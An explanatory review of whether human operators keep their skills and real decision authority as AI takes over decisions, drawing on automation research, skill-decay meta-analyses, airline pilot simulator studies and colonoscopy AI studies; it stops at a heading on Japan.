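# Measuring whether people keep their skills, and who really decides, as decisions pass to AI

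## Three questions about handing decisions to AI

Organisations now let AI systems make, or very nearly make, decisions that trained people used to make, such as which scans need a second look, which patients may renew a prescription, and which changes to a program go live. The operator, the person who used to make the decision, usually stays to supervise the AI or to take over when it fails. Concern about operators goes back to autopilots and automated process plants, long before present-day AI, and much of the vocabulary and some of the data still come from those fields.

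Handing decisions to AI raises three questions. Do operators keep their skills once the AI does most of the work? Who or what comes to control the decisions over the years, while the law or the organisation's rules still name a person as the decision-maker? And at what number should a sector act? The number might be a minimum level of human skill, a minimum amount of practice or a maximum share of decisions delegated, and it is called a threshold if it triggers a rule.

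An organisation's most readily available figure, how well the work goes with the AI running, cannot be used to answer any of the three questions. Suppose an AI gets 97 cases in 100 right and its operator catches two of the three errors, so that together they get 99 right. Over two years the operator loses the ability to catch any errors, while the supplier improves the AI until it gets 99 right by itself. The joint score is still 99. No one can tell from this score how the operator would do without the AI, or who has been deciding, since the score could be 99 with either a careful reviewer or one who signs everything. No one can derive a threshold from it either, because it does not record how skill varies with practice.

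*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) offers a similar hypothesis, that long reliance on AI may leave routine performance acceptable while the underlying skill weakens, and that the loss may become visible only when conditions change. The paper supports this with a simulation, but the simulation's rules assume that people learn much less from a task when AI helps them, so it illustrates the hypothesis without testing it.

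### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem, though it covers older automation in process plants and flight decks, not AI. It describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator must then monitor the automatic system, take over when it fails, and do any tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection.

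Taking over from automation is hard because it happens when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. But manual skill deteriorates without use, and the automation has removed the practice. An experienced plant operator can move the output smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of watching, the experienced operator may control the plant like a novice, and may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from a clumsy correction.

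Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. Operators build a working understanding of a plant by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must step in at once has no time to do this, so they also lack knowledge of the plant's current state.

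Watching an automatic system is no easier, because even motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since they can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also argued that if management installed the system because it decides better than the operator, the operator can at most judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

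The most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may therefore need the largest investment in training. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, though she noted that unforeseen faults can't be simulated. She also warned against raising the failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting the system. That objection is relevant to seeded errors, a recurring test in the AI literature in which someone deliberately inserts a wrong recommendation, under safeguards, to see whether the operator catches it.

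Bainbridge gave reasons to expect a loss of skill but did not measure its size or speed. The worry has hardly changed since. In July 2026 the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applied it to AI, arguing that people stay competent to oversee a system by practising the work that the system now does. The article is an opinion piece, so it shows that the concern is current but is not evidence that it is justified.

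### What a fall in scores can mean

Unaided performance is how well the operator does the task with the AI switched off. If it falls after an AI is introduced, there are at least three possible explanations.

Deskilling is a lasting fall in the unaided performance of someone who once had the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses the word in nearly the same way, for the wasting of a skill the learner once had. Disengagement is a temporary fall in effort or attention during regular AI use that disappears after the AI is withdrawn. The theory in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates attention, which varies over minutes and hours, from competence, which erodes over weeks to years. Failure to acquire occurs when beginners work with AI from the start and never gain the skill, so they have no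 earlier score from which to measure a decline.

Suppose an insurer tests its twenty claims assessors without AI, introduces an AI, and tests the team again a year later with the AI off. The average score falls from 80% to 70%. The figures in the table are invented.

| What happened | Before the AI | A year later, AI off | After four more weeks without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling: all twenty lost skill | 80 | 70 | 72 |
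| Disengagement: all twenty had stopped concentrating | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Failure to acquire: ten veterans left, ten beginners replaced them | 80 | 70 (veterans 80, beginners 60) | 71 (veterans 80, beginners 62) |

The before-and-after comparison is the same in every row, so it cannot show which remedy is needed. Retraining the veterans would be wasted in the last case, and in the middle case it would address ability when the problem is attention. A harder batch of claims in the second test would produce the same ten-point fall even if the people had not changed. These possibilities matter when interpreting the best-known clinical result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports a Polish study in which doctors' detection of growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine.

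Even the final column can mislead. Margondai and colleagues cite a century of memory research in which relearning is much faster than first learning. Assessors who had lost skill might therefore score near 80 again after four weeks of ordinary work, and look as though they had only been inattentive. The first cases after the AI is switched off are better for telling the two apart, especially if the assessors know it is off and have a reason to try hard, because an expert who had only stopped concentrating can then do well at once. The distinction matters in practice for anyone who must take over in an emergency, because they need the skill on the first day, even if they could regain it within a month.

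### Doing the task and checking the AI

Supervisory skill is the ability to notice that the AI is wrong and to correct it. It may differ from the ability to do the task unaided. A translator who writes well may trust a fluent machine translation too much. An editor who could not have written the text may still notice that a sentence contradicts the one before it.

Sánchez's review contains evidence that wrong AI advice can mislead people who have kept their skills. In a mammography experiment and an eye-tracking study, readers' accuracy dropped sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In a separate trial, wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. People can also make the opposite error and fail to benefit from good advice. In a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4, a model from 2023, and 74% without it, although the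 model alone scored 92%.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) questioned participants in three waves and asked about their confidence in each skill separately. For complex tasks in the last wave, confidence was 63.6% for solving the problem alone and 59.1% for verifying the AI's answer. These figures describe what people believed they could do, not how well they did it, so they cannot show how far the two skills diverge.

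Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without weighing other available evidence. It leads operators to overlook problems the system missed and to follow incorrect prompts. Deference is broader. It means accepting a recommendation because the AI made it, rather than agreeing after independent judgement. A person who knows that the AI errs less often than people do may reasonably defer to it, yet contribute nothing to catching its errors.

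### How fast skills fade without practice

Psychologists have measured forgetting for more than a century, mostly by training people on a task and testing them again after a break without practice. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from such studies and kept 178 after removing outliers. They measured the loss as an effect size, which is the change in the average score divided by the spread of scores between people. An effect size of −1 means that the average person scores about as well after the break as someone at the 16th percentile did before it.

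Their abstract describes a decline from almost no loss immediately after training to −1.4 after more than a year. Tatel (2023) reprints the full results by interval in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, and they are less regular.

| Time without practice | Results pooled | Corrected effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
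| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Half of the results cover a week or less, and only three cover more than a year. The tasks also differ between intervals, which probably explains why people seem to have lost less after two months than after two weeks. The difference between physical and cognitive tasks is more useful here, because most of the decisions that pass to AI are cognitive. Performance fell by 0.75 on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive ones. But 88% of the data points came from laboratory studies, some of which used material as artificial as nonsense syllables.

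Arthur and colleagues' effect size of −1.4 means that about 92% of the scores before the break were higher than the average score after it. They describe it as performance below 92% of the earlier level, but an effect size doesn't measure the percentage of skill that people kept.

Later studies have found different patterns of skill loss. Wang's 2010 meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, combined 111 effects and found an overall loss of only 0.38, with no clear linear relation between the loss and how long a skill went unused. Tatel gathered 1,352 effects from 457 sources, but only for skills with a motor component, such as resuscitation or surgical technique. These skills declined roughly linearly, by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates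 that people lose half of what they gain in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

Tatel suspects that even these figures are too low. Many studies average several attempts at the retest, during which people relearn, and 378 of the effects showed people doing as well or better after the break. Occasional chances to practise slowed the loss of accuracy, which would interest anyone setting a minimum amount of practice. But none of this research covers someone who watches an AI do the task all day, and so is neither practising nor wholly away from the work.

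The usual simple model of forgetting is the decay curve S(t) = S₀·exp(−kt), where S₀ is skill when practice stops, t is the time since then, and k is the rate of forgetting. With a starting score of 80 and k at 0.03 a month, the score falls to about 56 after a year and halves every 23 months. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, fitted a related curve to the trend from Arthur and colleagues and obtained half-lives near 48 days for cognitive tasks and 106 days for physical ones. These half-lives are the time until half of the eventual loss has occurred, not until half of the skill is gone. The unevenness of the table above is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

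The simple curve omits practice altogether. Krakauer's own model puts it back. Let C be competence, x the share of the work that a person hands to the tool, r the rate of learning, μ the rate of forgetting and M the highest competence that practice with this tool can produce. Then

dC/dt = r(1 − x)(M − C) − μxC

The first term is learning from the work the person still does, and the second is loss through the work handed over. If the person hands over everything, x is 1, the learning term is zero, and competence follows the simple decay curve. If x stays at some lower value, competence settles above zero, at r(1 − x)M / (r(1 − x) + μx). With invented monthly rates of 0.10 for learning and 0.03 for forgetting, and M set to 1, a person who delegates half the work settles at 77% of full competence, and one who delegates four-fifths settles at 45%. A sector that measured both rates for its own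 task could use such a formula to derive a limit on delegation.

Other omissions are harder to fix. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) lets skill drift towards a default level instead of zero, and says its equation was chosen for modelling convenience, not as a claim about how people learn. In Krakauer's full model, people also rely on the tool more as their competence declines, so a small increase in its availability can tip them into lasting dependence. Krakauer rates the evidence for that tipping point as moderate and indirect.

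Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, put the danger point at an AI capability of about 0.85 on a scale where 1 is expert human level. It would be unwise to base a rule on this figure, which comes from a simulation. They fitted each of their four forgetting rates to a single observation, and the 25-fold range they report across fields compares a rate per session with a rate per month.

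### Formal and real authority

The standard tools for studying who decides come from economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders formally control the board, but in practice the board may follow the top executives, who often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

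In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) must choose one of several projects that look alike at first. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal knows what the projects are worth, she picks the best one, whatever the agent recommends. Otherwise she approves the agent's proposal, because a blind choice might turn out much worse and the agent's favourite is worth something to her on average. So the agent in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e. If e is 0.9 and the principal's chance of being informed drops from 0.6 to 0.1, that probability rises from 0.36 to 0.81, even though the rules are the same and the principal could still overturn every proposal.

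Whoever holds the information effectively makes the decision. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload, urgency and a superior's reputation for not interfering. An office that gives one reviewer several hundred AI recommendations a day creates both overload and urgency.

The model concerns people, whose private interests may differ from the boss's. The mechanism doesn't require an AI to have such interests, because the rubber stamp results from the boss's ignorance. Delegating to AI does lose one advantage, since a subordinate in the model tries harder when given more real authority, and software needs no such encouragement. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI, and adds that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers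 keep the formal sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that human approval has substance only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation.

Skill and authority are connected, because an operator who has lost the skill has to work harder to understand a case and will more often approve it without reading it. But even a fully competent reviewer has little real authority with only forty seconds per file, however well they score without AI. The model doesn't show how quickly authority shifts over the years, which can only be learned from records of actual decisions.

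Organisations can easily record the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that the human changes or rejects. On its own, it is a poor guide to how carefully people review those recommendations. If an AI is wrong in 3 cases out of 100, a reviewer who overrides only the errors and catches them all has a rate of 3%, but so does one who rejects 3% of recommendations at random. In a month when the AI makes no mistakes, a careful reviewer overrides nothing, and so does one who approves everything without checking. Distinguishing between these reviewers requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

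## Airline pilots and hand flying

Airline pilots have supervised automation for longer than almost any other operators, and researchers can test them in simulators with the automation switched off. An autopilot holds a height, heading or route using calculations that engineers fixed in advance, and it does not learn from data as today's AI does. But pilots, like the operators Bainbridge described, watch a system that rarely fails and take over when it does. The UK regulator, the CAA, warned in *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004) that crews might no longer have the skills to react properly to failures or programming errors.

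*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) describes an accident in which the crew of an Airbus A321 chose to hand-fly an approach to Nottingham East Midlands airport. They had forgotten to select one guidance mode, ended up slightly too high, and switched the guidance off. The pilot then could not keep the approach steady, let the speed fall too far, and struck the tail on the runway. Investigators found no fault in the aircraft. One accident cannot show whether a pilot lost a skill or never had much of it, so simulators provide better evidence.

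### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it.

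Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. They flew some runs by hand with a flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, and others by hand on "raw data", meaning the basic instruments alone. For comparison, they also flew the arrival on autopilot. The researchers counted an error if a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or if the course needle reached the end of its scale.

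Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they practised on raw data even sometimes, yet most of their flying stayed within these limits. On the raw-data arrival, they left the course once in 48 assignments and missed 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes. With the autopilot on, they never left the course and missed 4 speeds and 1 altitude. They were weakest at holding speed in the missed approach, where they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition, though only 2 of 32 in the other.

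The researchers then took away the flight management computer, so that pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and a chart. All 16 had trained thoroughly on beacons but no longer practised with them.

| Task without the flight management computer | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
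| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Find the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot avoided all of these errors. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four of them read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud, and then did not descend to it.

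In the last part of the experiment, Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. Bainbridge's worry about operators losing trust hardly applies to these seeded errors, because they occurred in a simulator. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but fewer worked out what it was or dealt with it well. When one altimeter lagged, 12 of 16 strayed from their altitude, including all five who had not looked at the other altimeters. Only 56% diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. When the researchers falsified every airspeed reading, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. The pilots were much better at noticing a fault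 than at resolving it, so supervisory skill itself has separate parts.

During normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their navigation skills unless they follow what the computer is doing. That is plausible, but with 16 pilots the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. An inattentive person might also navigate badly without having lost any skill.

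The study has no scores from before these pilots flew automated aircraft. It also had no comparison group of pilots who still used beacons daily, so it can't show how many errors are normal at an unfamiliar airport with a copilot told not to help. Some of the evidence that cognitive skills fade faster comes from an older experiment, which Casner and colleagues set out to follow up. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who reported the experiment in 1971, trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' control of the aircraft had declined little, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly. Arthur and colleagues' pooled results also show larger losses on cognitive tasks than on physical ones.

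### Recent practice and fine control

Two larger studies found more decline in hand-flying skills. Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fare airline just after they passed their annual licence check. Each flew an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic control of engine power, and then had to abandon the landing. An examiner rated 22% of the pilots "tolerable", meaning not necessarily dangerous but not an example to others. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and disagreed with the first about one.

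Pilots who had hand-flown more approaches in the past month held their speed more steadily on the approach Ebbatson measured. After adjusting for total flying hours, the correlation between recent practice and speed variation was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the remaining variation between pilots. Total hours did not predict any measure of performance. Long experience on older, less automated aircraft was sometimes associated with gentler control movements, but not with more accurate flying. Of the roughly seventy measures Ebbatson tested, twelve were significantly related to recent practice, compared with the three or four expected by chance.

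*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) compared 126 pilots whom one European airline had picked at random. Volunteers might have been unusually confident fliers. The pilots flew a raw-data approach by hand in a simulator. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a follow-up on the same pilots, gives the make-up of the four groups.

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Flight hours | Landings in past 30 days |
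|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul predicted accuracy better than any other factor, including total experience and years since flight school. Comparing these groups is a fairly good test of the effect of frequent practice, because short-haul captains land seven times as often as long-haul first officers, even though they are older and left flight school about six years earlier.

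Pilots on an approach follow two radio beams. The localizer marks the line of the runway, and the glide slope marks the angle of descent. A display shows the pilots' distance from each beam in dots, and the licence limit is one dot. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, short-haul pilots were off by an average of 0.12 to 0.18 dots, depending on the beam and on how actively they corrected. Long-haul pilots were off by an average of 0.24 to 0.41 dots.

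These results are compatible with Casner's. On the approach, Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, so a pilot who averages 0.4 dots and one who averages 0.15 would normally both score zero. The other two studies recorded every small deviation and set harder tasks, one with a dead engine and the other with gusty wind. They also compared well-practised pilots with less practised ones, whereas only two of Casner's sixteen pilots did any raw-data practice, so that study could hardly have revealed its effect. The three studies suggest that control becomes less precise without practice but usually stays within safe limits.

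*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier paper by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues from the same German project, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers deviated by more than one dot at some point, which would have failed them in a licence test. With so few pilots, this gap could be due to chance (an exact test gives a probability of about 7%), but the average deviations of the two groups differed clearly.

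### What one-time comparisons cannot show

All of these researchers tested each pilot only once, so a gap between two groups of pilots may have causes other than deskilling.

The main rival explanation for the German project's results is the difference between the aircraft. The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots the A340, which is more than four times as heavy. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues say they cannot assume pilots can hand-fly them identically. Simulator training may also have contributed. In the comparison of captains with first officers, the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying in their last two sessions, while the captains had worked more on command decisions.

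Ebbatson's pilots all flew the same type of aircraft, so aircraft type cannot explain the differences between them. But they had some choice over how often to switch off the autopilot, and those who were good at hand flying may have done it more. This is less of a problem in the airline comparison, because long-haul pilots get few landings regardless of skill. Because each study addresses the other's weakness, recent practice probably does improve control.

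Disengagement is an unlikely explanation for either result, since the pilots knew that the automation was off and that someone was assessing them.

Neither study shows how fast the skill fades or how much practice is enough. The German pilots clustered at about 3 and about 16 landings a month, so the data don't show where between them accuracy starts to decline. To find that point, researchers would need to follow the same pilots as their practice changes, for instance when they move from short-haul to long-haul.

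### Several skills in one score

"Flying by hand" includes at least holding the aircraft on its path, controlling speed, keeping track of position, noticing a fault and working out what to do about it. If these skills fade at different rates, the result of a test depends on how much of the test covers each one.

Suppose that control and navigation both start at 90 points and follow the simple decay curve, at invented rates of 0.01 a month for control and 0.06 for navigation. After a year without practice, control is at about 80 and navigation at about 44. If the pass mark is 70, an examiner who gives control four-fifths of the weight gets a score of 73 and passes the pilot, while an examiner who weights the two skills equally gets 62 and fails the same pilot. If the pilot passes, the airline would also see no reason in the overall score to offer training in navigation, which the pilot can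 no longer do well. Setting a separate minimum score for each skill would avoid both problems.

A study's conclusions also depend on what it measures. Researchers who measured only deviations of 300 feet and 10 knots would have concluded that automation does little harm, while measuring only beacon navigation would have led them to conclude that it does a great deal.

### Recency rules and simulator checks

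Aviation regulators have long set thresholds for practice. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and three landings within the past 90 days, in their type of aircraft or an approved simulator. European rules are similar. Outside the airlines, according to Casner and colleagues, a pilot without passengers can go almost two years without flying and still legally fly by sight, but loses the right to fly by instruments after six months. They think early research on forgetting influenced these limits, because instrument flying depends more on cognitive skills.

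Like minimum caseloads in medicine, a recency rule counts recent activity, in this case takeoffs and landings, instead of measuring skill. The long-haul first officers in the German project averaged 2.4 landings in 30 days, or about seven in 90, which is more than twice the three the rule requires. Yet long-haul pilots had the poorer control. The rule also sets no minimum time flying by hand. A pilot can let the autopilot fly nearly everything between the initial climb and the last minutes before touchdown, never navigate without the computer, and still comply.

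Periodic simulator checks measure performance directly, and a pass certifies that the pilot met the required standard on a list of manoeuvres that day. All of Ebbatson's pilots had just passed one, but the examiner then found 22% of them merely tolerable. The captains who exceeded the licence limits in the German project attended four simulator sessions a year. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and also found performance below the US airline licence standard.

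This may be partly because pilots know when a check is coming and can prepare for it. Checks and training also tend to include failures pilots have seen before. In Casner's experiment, pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better with the three faults than those who had not. The researchers suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

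### The 2016 audit and the 2022 guidance

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) examined how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, oversees these skills. Government auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines. The FAA estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time in flight, but it had no way to find out how often pilots flew by hand. In 2013 it had encouraged airlines to provide more manual flying, but three years later it had not checked whether they had done so.

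The auditors found even less on monitoring, which only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess whether a pilot was monitoring the aircraft, except by listening for crew members' announcements to each other. A pilot can make these announcements out of habit, as with the log entries that Bainbridge distrusted. The DOT Office of Inspector General mentions a better method from industry experts, which is to measure whether pilots detect changes to the autopilot settings or deviations from the flight path. An examiner could introduce such changes on purpose, as Casner and colleagues did with instrument faults.

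AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016) reports that the audit ended with two recommendations, one on monitoring and one on manual flying. The FAA gave fuller guidance in *Flightpath Management* (2022), which covers manual flying, the management of automated systems, monitoring, and control of the aircraft's energy. It encourages airlines to let pilots hand-fly whole departures and arrivals from time to time, and to have them practise with different combinations of systems switched off. The second suggestion fits the conclusion of Casner and colleagues that hand flying with the flight director on is probably not enough to keep pilots' instrument reading sharp, because the display shows them which movements to make.

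The FAA still lists the document as active, but it recommends practices and does not require a set number of hand-flown approaches per month. To set such a number, a regulator would need to know how much each pilot flies by hand and how well. Airlines may already hold much of the data. Ebbatson calculated the accuracy scores from simulator data in the same format that aircraft flight recorders use, and a formula combining four of the measures matched the examiner's verdict for about 90% of pilots. That figure is probably too high, because Ebbatson built and checked the formula on the same pilots, and the study did not apply it to real flights. If the formula also works on real flights, an airline could track each pilot's precision from month to month without waiting for the next check. The airline would still need a simulator to test navigation and the handling of faults, because pilots have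 little occasion to show either on ordinary flights with the computer running.

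## Colonoscopy: three studies that disagree

Clinics that perform colonoscopies already keep a running record of performance, like the one airlines could build from flight data. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while searching the lining for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor normally removes them during the same examination. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Clinics track it because patients of doctors with a high ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

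Doctors miss about a quarter of adenomas in a single examination, according to research cited in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Sometimes the camera never passes the growth, and sometimes it appears on the screen but the doctor does not recognise it. Computer-aided detection, the AI in all the studies below, helps only with the second problem. It draws a box in real time around anything on the screen that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether it is one.

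*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. The benefit is often smaller in everyday practice. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, a study of 17,604 colonoscopies, found an ADR of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it, and most of the gain came from very small adenomas. Zhou's unit at Stanford saw no gain in a three-month trial and did not keep the system.

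ADR measures skill less directly than a simulator test does, because nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma to find. Suppose a doctor finds an adenoma in nine out of ten patients who have one. The doctor's ADR will be about 29% if 32 out of 100 patients have adenomas, but about 23% if only 25 do, with no change in skill. Anyone who compares ADR between two periods has to rule out a change in the share of patients with adenomas.

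### Poland: a fall within months

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) published the best-known result, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They used records from four Polish clinics that had joined a trial of AI in late 2021. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with examinations done without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived, because doctors were still getting used to the tool.

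The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, with the AI off, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for the patients' age group, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). The odds are the number of examinations that found an adenoma divided by the number that did not.

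Budzyń and colleagues call this deskilling, but they suggest that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it, which is closer to disengagement. Lack of practice is unlikely to have eroded the doctors' skills much in three months, because they had nearly 28 years of experience on average and still did 648 of their 1,382 later examinations (47%) without AI.

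Some laboratory evidence fits the explanation of reduced attention. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was marking polyps. But the experiment doesn't show that doctors who have used the AI also search less widely when it is off.

### What else changed in Poland

The study had no comparison group, so the researchers could not check whether ADR also fell over the same six months at clinics that did not adopt AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

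The other known change came on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, when Poland suspended its national screening programme, which had been sending people without symptoms for colonoscopy. This gave the clinics room for more diagnostic patients, and they took many from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been able to wait may have had fewer adenomas than those the clinics saw earlier.

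The recorded differences between the two groups of patients are too small to account for the result. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower ADR, but the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to lower ADR by six points, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, far more than the change in the median suggests. Adjustment changed the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69. But researchers can adjust only for what clinics record, and clinics did not record the reason for more than a third of the examinations. Zhou adds that the paper does not make clear whether the later patients who had an examination without AI were chosen at random.

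The results on days with AI are a further reason for doubt. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations (186 of 734), a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. If the patients and the doctors' skill had stayed the same, the detection rate with AI should have been near 34%. Fewer adenomas among the later patients would explain the shortfall. Hurried inspection would too, because the software cannot mark a polyp that the camera never shows. The clinics' data did not include how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

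Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures. During the second period, AI seemed to raise ADR by three points, from 22.4% to 25.3%, but ADR with AI was still three points lower than in the months before AI was introduced. They suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in the same way, by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

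ADR fell in all four clinics, but by very different amounts. The second-period counts in this table are each clinic's total minus its first-period count.

| Clinic | Before AI | After AI arrived, AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
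| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Clinics 1 and 3 started highest and fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean. A clinic with an unusually high score in one period probably had some good luck, so its next score will tend to be closer to its usual level. The doctors show the same pattern, with the five women starting at 37.5%, the 14 men at 25.2%, and both groups ending at 22.4%. Regression to the mean is therefore a good reason not to conclude that AI harms the best clinics most, or women more than men. It is a weaker objection to the overall result, because the researchers did not choose these clinics for their high scores. It would explain the overall fall only if the four clinics together had good luck that autumn, which nobody can check with just three months of earlier data.

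The doctors' detection rate for advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones most likely to become cancer, was almost the same before (0.062 per examination) and after (0.063). They may have been overlooking only small growths, which are harder to see and matter less. But they found only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, and the confidence interval includes changes of up to roughly half the original rate in either direction.

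A few months later, the Polish researchers replied in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect was real. That description is fair. The fall is probably too large to be chance alone, but the study cannot separate a change in the doctors from a change in their patients.

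### Japan: three years without a visible decline

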